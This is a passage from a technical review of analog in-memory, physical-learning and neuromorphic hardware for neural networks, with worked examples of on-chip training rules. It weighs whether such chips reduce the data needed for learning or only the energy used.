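The first two rows come from Büchel and colleagues and the third from Karfakis and Gupta, who used different tests and stronger errors. A third approach keeps the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, called adapters. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that adapters raised the score of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 under simulated noise from 37.98% to 70.74%, still about 15 points below the digital model.

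The first two models needed more training data because of the analog hardware. The additional 20 billion tokens are less than 1% of the number used to pretrain each model, but about 100 times the number Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood. The models generated these tokens themselves, so the method required no new human text. Büchel and colleagues saw strong gains as they increased the number of tokens from 1 billion to 20 billion.

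### Attention in memory

A transformer's attention layers store lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token and use them when processing later tokens. Phase-change memory is unsuitable for storing these lists because writing to it is slow, uses a lot of energy and wears out the devices. In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) propose storing each number as charge on a small capacitor instead.

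Their design writes one new column for each token and overwrites the oldest once it holds 1,024. The charge leaks with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but the circuits are fast enough that the oldest of the 1,024 tokens would still keep about 85% of its stored value. The design also passes signals between its two main stages as pulses of varying length, which avoids an energy-intensive conversion.

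The researchers simulated the circuits and tested their effect on the smallest version of GPT-2. After further training, the model scored 43.9% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary GPT-2. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 27.9%, compared with 32.6% for the ordinary GPT-2.

The estimated energy for attention was 90,000 times lower than on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and 40,000 times lower than on a small embedded GPU. Leroux and colleagues round this up to five orders of magnitude, while a November review, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), gives four. Both figures cover only attention. If attention used half of a model's energy, eliminating that use would only halve the total.

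When Leroux and colleagues started from GPT-2's existing weights, their model reached GPT-2's level in under 3,000 training steps, whereas the same design starting from random weights took more than 13,000. At about 2 million tokens per step, that is roughly 6 billion tokens instead of 26 billion. The saving came from GPT-2's earlier training, since both runs used the same simulated hardware.

### The Peking University chip

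In July 2026 researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a phase-change chip that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain from medical scans. The team claims the chip is 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, according to the South China Morning Post (Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*).

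The system starts with a smooth surface and gradually bends it into shape, using a small neural network to calculate each movement. Large steps save time but cause errors, so the program has to keep searching for a suitable step size. In the chip, a device's conductance represents the step size. The researchers use the device's predictable natural drift to carry out this search, as Maier (2026) explains in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*.

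At the strictest error tolerance, the chip takes 426 milliseconds to reconstruct a surface and a GPU takes about 21 seconds, about 50 times as long. At the loosest tolerance, the chip takes 3.8 milliseconds and the GPU takes 1.8 seconds, more than 470 times as long. These comparisons combine measured chip times with a simulation of the rest of the system. The chip is also 3.8 to 36 times faster than the best specialised digital chips for this kind of calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power.

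The speed-up depends on a close match between one physical effect and one algorithm. The crossbars, which hold grids of at most 128 by 128 weights, are used for running the network, so the result concerns the time and power needed to reconstruct a surface, not how many scans the network needs to learn from.

### EnCharge and Mythic

EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton, advertises an analog accelerator called the EN100. It multiplies with capacitors instead of memristors, which avoids a continuous flow of current. By the company's figures, the chip performs 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per joule. EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, says published chips of this kind reach 150 trillion per joule for the multiplication alone. If the EN100 matches that, multiplication accounts for only about 16% of its power.

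The EN100 also keeps models too big for its analog arrays in ordinary memory beside them, and has to stream the weights from there. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculates how this limits the speed of a language model with 7 billion one-byte weights. Every token requires reading 7 gigabytes, and the memory supplies 68 gigabytes a second, so the chip can generate at most about 10 tokens a second. EnCharge claims up to 20 times better performance per watt than competing products but has not published benchmarks to support this.

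Mythic stores weights in flash memory cells. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that the company needs a digital partner, Videantis, for the rest. In an interview in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), the two companies suggest that the combination could be 100 times as efficient as GPUs. If matrix multiplication also accounts for 95% of the energy, a hundredfold gain would require cutting the energy used by the digital part at least fivefold, even if the analog part used none. Both companies promote their chips for running trained models efficiently, not for learning from less data.

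### Why training on the chip is harder

A crossbar suits backpropagation well in one respect, because it can send error signals backwards through the same devices it uses for the forward pass. The circuit applies the error signals as voltages to the columns and reads the currents from the rows, so the real conductances, including any mismatches, multiply the signals. This removes part of the difficulty that led Hinton to look for alternatives to backpropagation.

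The chip can also update the weights in place. Each weight should change in proportion to its input multiplied by its error signal. The chip sends random pulses along the row at a rate set by the input, and along the column at a rate set by the error. A device changes only when two pulses coincide. If the row has a pulse 40% of the time and the column 50%, the pulses coincide 20% of the time, which is the product of the two rates.

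The devices themselves are the main obstacle, because a pulse that should raise the conductance does not have the same effect as one that should lower it. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, model devices whose steps shrink as they approach their limits. In a simple version, a weight w lies between −1 and 1, and a pulse changes it by

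upward step = δ × (1 − w)

downward step = δ × (1 + w)

With δ at 0.05 and a weight of 0.5, an upward pulse raises the weight to 0.525, but the following downward pulse lowers it to 0.449. Ten such pairs bring it down to about 0.16. The gradients cancel out, so the weight should have stayed at 0.5. Instead it moves towards its symmetry point, where upward and downward steps are equal, which is near zero here but differs between devices.

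This asymmetry spoils gradient descent near a good solution. Gradients from different examples largely cancel out there, and the asymmetry then pulls the weights away from their learned values.

### Tiki-Taka

A family of methods called Tiki-Taka avoids applying every gradient directly to the weights. In the second version, training works like this:

1. One crossbar holds the weights, and another collects the gradients.
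2. Every example sends pulses to the gradient crossbar. Random gradients cancel and leave its devices near their symmetry points, while gradients that keep pointing the same way push them away.
3. Every few examples, the chip reads one row of the gradient crossbar and subtracts the symmetry points, which a third crossbar stores as reference values.
4. A digital memory adds up these readings.
5. When the total for a weight passes a threshold, the weight's device receives a single pulse.

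With this method, the asymmetry that destroyed the weights helps clear noise from the gradient crossbar. *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that the simulated networks it trained on very asymmetric devices did as well as those trained on perfectly symmetric ones.

However, the second version depends on accurate reference values. Rasch and colleagues simulated a small crossbar learning a known set of weights, using devices with only 20 distinct levels. Applying gradients directly left errors of more than 25%, and Tiki-Taka reduced them to about 5%. The error rose to 9% when the reference values were off by about 5% of the full range, and values stored in real resistive devices are typically off by at least that much.

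Rasch and colleagues propose two remedies. One periodically reverses the sign of the gradients going into the crossbar and reverses it back when reading them, so that a constant offset cancels out. The other, AGAD, does this too, but it also estimates the reference from recent readings and does not need the third crossbar. In the simulations, AGAD's accuracy hardly depended on the original offset.

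The networks are still small. Three that Rasch and colleagues simulated had 77,000 to 235,000 weights. Their largest, an image-recognition transformer, had 4.3 million, about a thirtieth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and they ran it only briefly because simulating every pulse takes a long time. Experiments on physical devices have used smaller tasks. *Analog Resistive Switching Devices for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Stecconi, Bragaglia and colleagues, 2024) presents the first resistive device to meet Tiki-Taka's main requirements, with more than 30 levels and a symmetry point only 5% off centre. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* describes running AGAD on a physical resistive-memory array.

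Studies use larger models only when most of the weights stay fixed. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) reports simulations with Llama models of up to 8 billion weights in which only small adapters were trained on analog devices. Büchel and colleagues call analog in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training".

Training on the chip is fast but does not reduce the number of examples needed. Rasch and colleagues estimate that AGAD takes about 62 nanoseconds per example to update a crossbar of 512 by 512 weights, compared with about 3,000 nanoseconds for a method that collects the gradients digitally. The number of passes through the training data was of the same order of magnitude as in ordinary digital training. This is expected, because Tiki-Taka performs gradient descent on imperfect devices.

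A crossbar could save some data by making it easy to update the weights after every example instead of after a large batch, but this would close very little of the data gap for language.

The data gap also makes the hardware problem worse, because memory devices wear out with use. In one simulated network, the busiest gradient devices received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per training example. At that rate, they would receive up to 4 billion pulses over a billion examples. The weight devices received about one ten-thousandth as many. On-chip training would be considerably more practical if networks needed fewer examples.

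### Learning a new case from one example

Some memristor systems do learn to recognise a new category from one or a few examples. They combine an ordinary neural network with a memory for new cases:

1. Engineers first train the network on many other categories, so that it turns each image into a list of useful features.
2. To learn a new category, the system passes one example through the network and writes its features into a column of a crossbar.
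3. To classify another image, it applies that image's features to the rows as voltages. The column with the largest current is the best match.

Suppose the memory holds one character with the features (1, 0, 1) and another with (0, 1, 1). A new drawing has the features (0.9, 0.2, 0.8). The first column gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the second gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the system classifies the drawing as the first character. Adding a third character requires one more column but no gradient descent.

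In *Robust high-dimensional memory-augmented neural networks*, Karunaratne and colleagues (2021) built a memory of this kind from more than 256,000 phase-change devices. It was nearly as accurate as conventional software on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Reis and colleagues (2021) designed a similar system with ferroelectric transistors.

One example is enough because of the network's earlier training. A network trained on all of Omniglot's standard training set has processed 19,280 drawings of 964 characters before it is tested on a new character. From those drawings it learns which differences between strokes distinguish characters and which are only variations in handwriting. A conventional computer with the same network and an ordinary memory would need just as many examples. The crossbar adds speed, because it compares a new drawing with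 every stored one at once. Researchers could measure how much the learned features contribute by keeping the memory and replacing the trained network with one that has random weights.

In-memory attention would give a language model a similar store of recent cases. Each token adds a column within nanoseconds while the model's weights stay fixed. The columns are much like the fast weights that Hinton hoped conductances would make practical. But Leroux and colleagues' design discards each column after 1,024 more tokens, so the model would have to change its weights to keep that information longer.

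## Circuits whose own physics does the learning

Training a crossbar with backpropagation takes extra circuitry to carry error signals from layer to layer. Some physicists and engineers avoid this by using circuits that settle into a steady state. When voltages are applied to a network of resistors, the currents quickly settle into the pattern that dissipates the least power, and the voltage at a chosen point is the network's output. If the network settles again with that point held closer to the right answer, voltages shift throughout the circuit. Each resistor can then adjust itself according to how the voltage across it changed. This method needs no model of the hardware, which Hinton wanted in a learning procedure for analog machines.

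The two main versions are equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016), and coupled learning, which Menachem Stern and colleagues introduced in *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020). They differ mainly in how they push the output towards the target.

### Settling twice

In a resistor network, coupled learning works like this:

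1. A supervisor applies the input voltages and lets the circuit settle. This is the free state.
2. The supervisor applies the same inputs but holds the output at a voltage closer to the target. This is the clamped state.
3. Each resistor compares the voltage drop across itself in the two states and changes its conductance.
4. The supervisor moves on to the next example.

*Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks* (2025) writes the change in a conductance k as

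Δk = (γ/η) × (V_free² − V_clamped²)

V is the voltage drop across that resistor, γ is the learning rate, and η is the fraction of the way to the target that the supervisor moves the output.

Take two resistors in series between 1 volt and 0 volts, each with a conductance of 1. The output is the voltage at the point between them, which settles at 0.5 volts, and the target is 0.6. With γ and η both set to 1, the supervisor holds the output at 0.6:

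| | Upper resistor | Lower resistor |
|---|---|---|
| Squared drop, free | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared drop, clamped | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Change in conductance | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| New conductance | 1.09 | 0.89 |

The new free output is 1.09 ÷ (1.09 + 0.89), or about 0.55 volts. Two more rounds bring it to 0.576 and then 0.589.

The rule works because holding the output away from its natural value takes extra power. A resistor with conductance k dissipates k × V², so with k in siemens the free circuit uses 0.50 watts and the clamped one 0.52. After one update, the difference falls from 0.02 watts to about 0.005. It reaches zero when the circuit produces the target output without being clamped.

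### What laboratories have built

A circuit cannot be in the free and clamped states at once. In *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (2021), Dillavou, Stern and colleagues therefore built two identical networks, one for each state, whose matching resistors always change together. The system had 16 pairs of resistors, each with 128 possible settings, and covered several square feet. To keep the electronics simple, each pair moved up or down by one setting, depending on which of its two voltage drops was larger.

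The network learned to identify three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. After training on 30 flowers, it classified more than 95% of another 120 correctly, compared with 98% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In another test, the researchers cut five connections, nearly a third of the network, one by one during training, and the network recovered each time.

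Those resistors made a linear network, which cannot compute XOR (on when exactly one of two inputs is on). In *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023) replaced each resistor with a transistor, whose conductance depends on a stored gate voltage and on the voltages at its two ends. A network of 32 pairs of these transistors learned XOR from its four possible cases and learned to fit a bent line through eight points.

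The circuit learned XOR from only four examples, but it saw each one roughly 12,500 times. Each presentation lasted 100 microseconds and the network took about five seconds to reach its final state, which makes about 50,000 presentations in total. The researchers kept the steps small so that the circuit could learn all four cases together. XOR has no other cases, so this experiment could not test how well the network generalises.

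Training the circuit takes far more energy than using it. The researchers estimate that producing an answer dissipates 10 to 20 picojoules in each transistor. The learning electronics draw about 100 milliwatts per pair of transistors, so ten seconds of XOR training took about 32 joules, roughly 100 billion times as much as one answer from the trained network. The researchers project that a microfabricated version could answer for about 0.15 picojoules per transistor, similar to the best analog chips, but this figure also excludes training. They expect later versions to need digital storage as well, because the capacitors that hold the gate voltages don't stay accurate for long.

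*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) surveys a wider range of machines. Researchers have trained a memristor crossbar with a similar two-state method. Others used equilibrium propagation on a D-Wave machine, which finds low-energy arrangements of interacting units that behave like magnets. They matched software's accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both experiments stored the results of one state in external memory while the hardware settled into the other, and Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues say that real energy savings will require doing without such memory.

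Another approach in the survey, physics-aware training, runs the input through the physical system but calculates the corrections with an approximate digital model of it. Researchers have used it to train optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including an optical one with 10,000 adjustable parameters. The method works despite some mismatch between the model and the physical system, but it requires a conventional computer during training.

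Momeni and colleagues project that learning through physical dynamics could eventually use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. They conclude that no method for training physical networks has yet matched backpropagation's scale and performance.

### Flawed parts

Local measurement avoids the layer-by-layer build-up of errors that backpropagation suffers on mismatched parts. But flaws still do harm, as Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, found with the 32-transistor circuit. The multiplier chip in each pair has a small offset voltage, which adds a constant error, B, to the measured difference:

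change in gate voltage = time × [A × (V_free² − V_clamped²) + B]

Here A sets the speed of learning. B has little effect at first, but it dominates as the circuit approaches the target, because the difference between the states shrinks while B does not. In the two-resistor example, when the free output has reached 0.59 volts, the squared voltage drops across the upper resistor differ between the states by only 0.0081, so a constant measurement error of 0.01 would be larger than the difference being measured.

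The error also makes the circuit forget. Any two conductances in the ratio 3 to 2 solve the two-resistor task, so the solutions form a line, and B can push the circuit along it without changing the output. The circuit's position on that line may matter for a different task. When the researchers trained the real circuit on two classes of examples in turn, it handled both if the classes alternated quickly. With a three-second cycle, its error on one class grew while it trained on the other. An accurate simulation of the circuit would have settled on a solution to both.

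Their remedy, overclamping, keeps the push on the output large even when the error is small, and shortens the update instead. With a fixed push of 0.1 volts, the difference across the upper resistor in the example would be 0.072 instead of 0.0081. On tasks that required dividing eight points into two groups, ordinary clamping did badly when the points were close together, while overclamping classified every point correctly.

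*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) applied a modified rule of this kind to the same type of circuit. In double descent, a pattern known from digital networks, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises when the model is just large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again. A circuit that shows this pattern resembles digital networks in how it generalises.

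### Larger networks in simulation

No transistor network of this type built in the laboratory has had more than 32 elements. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger ones using the manufacturer's model of a real transistor. A network of 1,247 transistors learned to recognise digits from 1,437 images of 8 by 8 pixels and got 353 of 360 test images right (98.1%). After the researchers added realistic component mismatches and measurement noise to the simulation, three retrained networks each scored 96.9%.

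Their largest network, with 13,664 transistors, learned to predict the next token in sentences about quantum mechanics that used a vocabulary of 122 tokens. It trained for 12 passes over 5,762 sentences. When the researchers set the randomness of its output low, all the sentences it generated were grammatical, and 57% did not appear in the training text. However, the inputs came from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, which had already placed tokens with similar meanings close together. The sentences also followed a fixed grammar, so this task was far simpler than learning ordinary language.

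The largest demonstration of equilibrium propagation ran on GPUs instead of a physical circuit. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on the 1.28 million photographs of the full ImageNet. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network settles by reducing the total squared error of these predictions. The network's five highest-ranked labels included the correct one for 86.8% of test images, compared with 87.8% for the same network trained by backpropagation.

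| Network | Built or simulated | Task | Training examples | Accuracy | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 resistor pairs | Built | Iris species | 30 | Over 95% | 98% |
| 32 transistor pairs | Built | XOR | 4 | All four cases | n/a |
| 147 transistors | Simulated | Radar signals | 280 | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| 1,247 transistors | Simulated | Small digits | 1,437 | 98.1% | About 96% |
| Ten-layer predictive coding network | Simulated | ImageNet, five guesses | 1.28 million | 86.8% | 87.8% |

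The conventional scores for radar signals and small digits come from linear classifiers, which are simpler than the nonlinear circuits, so the circuits' higher scores are weak evidence of a better learning rule. Only the ImageNet row compares two ways of training the same network.

### The same gradient from the same examples

Equilibrium propagation doesn't fix the output at a chosen value. It adds a small penalty for being wrong to the energy that the system minimises, so the system settles into a slightly better state. In a circuit this amounts to feeding in a current proportional to the error. If E is the system's energy, C is the cost of its error and β is the strength of the nudge, the nudged system minimises

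F = E + β × C

and the gradient for a weight w is approximately

(slope of F with respect to w when nudged − slope of F with respect to w when free) ÷ β

Scellier and Bengio proved that this becomes exact as β approaches zero, and *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) describes the resulting update as converging to backpropagation's.

The two-resistor circuit shows the same convergence. Gradient descent would raise one conductance and lower the other by equal amounts. Clamping the output all the way to the target changed them by +0.09 and −0.11. Moving the output a tenth of the way gives +0.099 and −0.101, and the smaller the move, the closer the changes come to +0.1 and −0.1. The match is less reliable in circuits with more outputs, and Kerjan and colleagues note that clamping does not generally follow the gradient of any cost, even when the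 move is tiny.

If two procedures compute the same gradient for the same model from the same example, they change the weights in the same way and so need the same number of examples to reach a given score. An ideal circuit trained by equilibrium propagation should therefore be no more sample-efficient than a GPU running backpropagation on a simulation of that circuit. The circuit's advantages would be that it uses less energy and can learn even if nobody has measured some of its parts.

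Experiments by Kerjan and colleagues support this. With one cost function, networks trained with equilibrium propagation had an error of 7.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and those trained with backpropagation had an error of 8.0%. On CIFAR-100, both had an error of 30.1%. The CIFAR-100 training curves varied with batch size but were almost the same for the two algorithms, so the networks learned at nearly the same rate throughout training.

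Settling more times per example doesn't change the argument, because it uses no extra data. In *PotentialEP* (2026), which trains image generators with equilibrium propagation, the system settles three times for each example, once freely and once with a nudge in each direction. The extra settling makes the gradient more accurate. On a digital computer it takes time, because the program must simulate it step by step, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists this as one of the method's main drawbacks.

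The argument applies only to the same model, and a physical network may be a different model from the usual ones. In *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements*, van Waarde, Scellier and Encho T. (2026) prove that a broad class of resistor networks can approximate only functions in which raising an input never lowers an output and adding the same voltage to every input adds it to the output too. This is one reason builders often read the answer as the difference between two outputs, since that difference can fall when an input rises.

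Such a restriction acts as a prior, so a network that has it might need fewer examples to learn a task that fits it. But software can impose the same restriction. Pandey and colleagues' simulated networks have all the restrictions of their transistors and run on an ordinary workstation.

### Settling before changing the weights

The argument from gradients also depends on the nudge being weak. A strong nudge can greatly change the activity inside a network before any weight changes, and the update may then usefully differ from the gradient. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued this in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely.

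In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it still smells the salmon. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A very small network can show the difference. An input of 1 represents seeing the river. It passes through one hidden unit to two outputs, which predict sound and smell. All three connections start with a weight of 1, so both predictions are 1. The new targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Only the sound prediction is wrong, so backpropagation weakens the connection to the sound output. But it also weakens the shared connection from the river to the hidden unit, which lowers the predicted smell.

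In prospective configuration, the outputs are held at their targets and the hidden activity h settles where the total squared mismatch is smallest:

(h − 1)² + (1 − h)² + (0 − h)²

The three terms are the mismatches with the river, the smell and the sound, and the minimum is at h = 2/3. Each connection then changes in proportion to its remaining mismatch and the activity feeding it. The connection to the smell grows stronger because the lower hidden activity now predicts too little smell. The table uses learning rates of 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.3 for prospective configuration, so that both methods weaken the shared connection by the same amount.

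| | Shared connection | Connection to sound | Connection to smell | Predicted sound | Predicted smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Prospective configuration makes slightly more progress on the sound and does less than half as much damage to the smell. If this happened throughout a large network, the learner would need fewer examples to repair what earlier updates had disturbed.

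Song and colleagues tested the principle in simulations, mostly on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They reported that it learned better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when there were few of them, and when the task changed during training. Animals learn under these conditions, so the results are relevant to the data gap, but the networks were tiny by current standards. The principle also reproduced patterns from learning experiments with people and rats.

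Larger tests are less encouraging. Kerjan and colleagues compared clamping with nudging in predictive coding networks. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-100, but on a reduced-size version of ImageNet the best form of nudging, which stays close to the gradient, did significantly better. This does not directly test Song and colleagues' claim, because the clamping could be partial and the network trained on the same images many times, which gave it many chances to relearn whatever an update had disturbed.

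If the advantage holds in larger networks, hardware could matter for sample efficiency, because a physical circuit settles in microseconds without any calculation. But researchers could first test the rule at scale on GPUs, since Kerjan and colleagues needed only about one round of simulated settling per layer. No circuit built so far has shown reduced interference. The 32-transistor network often used strong clamping, but flaws in its parts made it lose one task while it learned another.

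### Companies betting on device physics

The company Rain, formerly Rain Neuromorphics, has worked on equilibrium propagation the longest. Moore reported in *Startup and Academics Find Path to Powerful Analog AI* that the method then worked only in simulation and that Rain planned a hardware proof of principle for late 2021. Rain's chief technology officer, Jack Kendall, later co-wrote the 2023 paper on the memristor experiment covered in Momeni and colleagues' survey. Rain's researchers also produced the ImageNet result, with support from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They measured accuracy on GPUs, and they say it is unclear whether hardware could run predictive coding networks efficiently.

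Extropic uses randomness in place of a steady state. Its circuits contain bits that flip at random with adjustable odds, and a network of them settles into a probability distribution from which it can draw samples, such as images. The company has built and measured small circuits that produce random bits. In October 2025 it estimated that a full system could generate simple black-and-white pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, based on simulations of the image model and a calculation of the planned hardware's energy use. Training estimates a gradient by comparing the network's behaviour with and without data held in place, so there is no particular reason to expect it to need fewer pictures.

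Naveen Rao, who previously founded the AI chip company Nervana, started Unconventional AI in 2025. That December he raised $475 million to develop computers that run neural networks directly through the physics of their circuits. His stated aim is to match the energy efficiency of biology, which concerns how much power a computer uses rather than how many examples it learns from.

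## Spiking chips that learn while in use

The circuits in the previous section learn from steady voltages. Most neuromorphic chips use spikes, as neurons do, and some can change their own weights while running. These self-adjusting chips come closer than other electronic hardware to learning immediately from single events, so they are a good test of whether brainlike design saves data as well as energy.

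### Computing only when a spike arrives

A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time. In a common model, the total is a voltage V that follows

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_rest) + I

I is the incoming current, C sets how slowly the voltage V responds, and g sets how fast V leaks back to its resting value. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets its voltage.

A weight has no effect while its input is zero, so an event-driven chip fetches a weight only when a spike arrives for it. If 90% of the neurons are silent, the chip ideally does a tenth of the work. GPUs gain much less from scattered zeros because their memory delivers data in continuous blocks and their processing units work in lockstep (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*).

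Learning can also be event-driven. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a local learning rule, changes a connection according to when the two neurons it joins spike, so connections between silent neurons stay the same. Other rules add a third signal, such as a reward, that determines whether the change takes place.

Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, distinguish digital chips, which simulate a neuron by calculating its voltage, from analog chips, which emulate it with a real voltage. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2 are both digital. Loihi 2 has room for a million neurons and 120 million synapses on 128 cores, and each core stores its weights beside the logic that uses and updates them. Its spikes can also carry a number instead of being simple pulses. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 analog neurons, each with a capacitor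 that holds the neuron's voltage. The capacitors are so small that the neurons run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones.

### Training with the chip in the loop

Mismatch between analog neurons makes a network trained in software less accurate on the chip. *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (2017) reports that 40 further training steps on the hardware, an earlier BrainScaleS system, brought accuracy back up to 95% on a simplified digit task with 30,690 training images.

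Cramer and colleagues trained BrainScaleS-2 with the chip in the loop from the start. As in physics-aware training, the hardware runs the network and an ordinary computer calculates the corrections with an approximate software model. Converters on the chip record the neurons' spikes and voltages. The computer inserts these recordings into the model, runs backpropagation, and writes the new weights to the chip.

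A spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, and the true gradient is zero. The researchers replaced the true gradient with a surrogate gradient, which treats the neuron's response as if it rose smoothly near the threshold.

They varied the neurons' thresholds and time constants to test how much mismatch the method could tolerate. Accuracy hardly changed until the spread reached 30%, a larger spread than an uncalibrated chip would have, even though the software model was still built for identical neurons.

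| Task | Accuracy on BrainScaleS-2 | Same network in software |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits, with rotated copies and dropout | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Spoken digits | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| Spoken digits, with randomly altered copies | 80.6% | 79.9% |

In the third row, the analog chip learned more than software did from the same recordings. Cramer and colleagues suspect that the chip's noise reduced overfitting. Giving the software randomly altered copies of the recordings produced nearly all of the same benefit.

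The trained chip classified 85,000 images a second on 200 milliwatts, or 2.4 microjoules per image. That figure excludes the energy used by the computer that calculated every weight update over 100 passes through the training images. Digital chips can also use little energy. Cramer and colleagues list one from Intel that used 1.7 microjoules per image at 97.9% accuracy, though Intel made it with a much newer process.

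### Learning new objects on Loihi 2

Loihi chips can update weights without an outside computer. Intel introduced the first one in 2018 with a programmable learning engine in every core, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, used the engine on Loihi 2 to learn 40 categories of household object from video. The system saw each frame once, in order, and had to learn from it before the next one arrived:

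1. A conventional network, already trained on ImageNet's photographs, turns the frame into a list of 1,280 features.
2. Each stored example, or prototype, belongs to one neuron, whose weights hold its features. The neuron computes the similarity y between the prototype and the new frame.
3. Every neuron's voltage starts at its own y and rises at the same rate, so the best match spikes first and silences the others.
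4. If the winner has the wrong label, or no neuron spikes in time, an unused neuron copies the new features into its weights.

With a threshold θ and a rise of β per time step, a neuron spikes after

t = (θ − y) ÷ β

steps. If θ is 1.5 and β is 0.1, a prototype with a similarity of 0.9 spikes after 6 steps and one with 0.6 after 9. A chip that waits 10 steps would treat any frame with a similarity below 0.5 to every prototype as something new.

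Hajizada and colleagues compared the chip with an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. They call one clip per category "1-shot", but each clip has 60 frames, so the 25-shot test used 1,500 frames per category.

| Method | Hardware | Accuracy after 1 clip | Accuracy after 25 clips | Energy per frame learned (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking prototypes | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.05 |
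| Ordinary prototypes | Jetson's processor | 57.0% | 93.0% | 3.52 |
| Replaying stored examples | Jetson's GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 17.04 |
| Streaming discriminant analysis | Jetson's GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 20.17 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use nearly the same algorithm. The conventional processor learned slightly more from the same frames, but Loihi 2 used a seventieth of the energy. Loihi 2 used less energy even though it performed over six times as many operations, because each operation runs at low power next to the memory that holds its weight.

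Discriminant analysis learned the most from 25 clips. It keeps a matrix of how every pair of features varies together, which a rule confined to one synapse cannot maintain. Restricting the algorithm to local rules makes it suit the chip, but in this experiment it therefore also reduced its sample efficiency somewhat.

The prototypes did protect old knowledge. By the end of the 1-shot test, a network that adjusted its last layer after each frame had fallen an average of 65 percentage points below its best accuracy on each category. The prototypes lost 13 points on Loihi 2 and 11 in software, so the protection came from the algorithm rather than the chip.

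As with the memristor memories, learning from so few clips depended on features trained in advance, in this case on a GPU. The energy figures exclude extracting those features from each frame. On the Jetson's GPU, extraction takes 24.0 millijoules above idle, compared with 1.15 for the prototype step. Moving only the prototype step to Loihi 2 would therefore save about 5% of the total, or 15% with a compressed feature network that uses 6.7 millijoules.

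*Enabling Efficient Processing of Spiking Neural Networks with On-Chip Learning* (2025) describes a speech test that also started from a trained network, which had learned 32 spoken keywords offline. The commercial neuromorphic chip Akida then learned three more, "backward", "follow" and "forward", from 160 recordings of each, and reached 94.74% accuracy. A preschooler can repeat "ibex" after far fewer hearings. Low-power learning of this kind doesn't require spikes. *FSL-HDnn* (2025) describes a conventional digital chip that learns new categories of images from a few examples while drawing 59 to 305 milliwatts.

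### One-shot plasticity in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a brain region central to remembering events, offers the best biological reason to expect more from such hardware. Some of its neurons fire only when an animal is in a particular place, called the neuron's place field. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* (Li and Roxin, 2023) notes that in mice, a neuron can gain a place field or shift an existing one after a single run along a virtual track.

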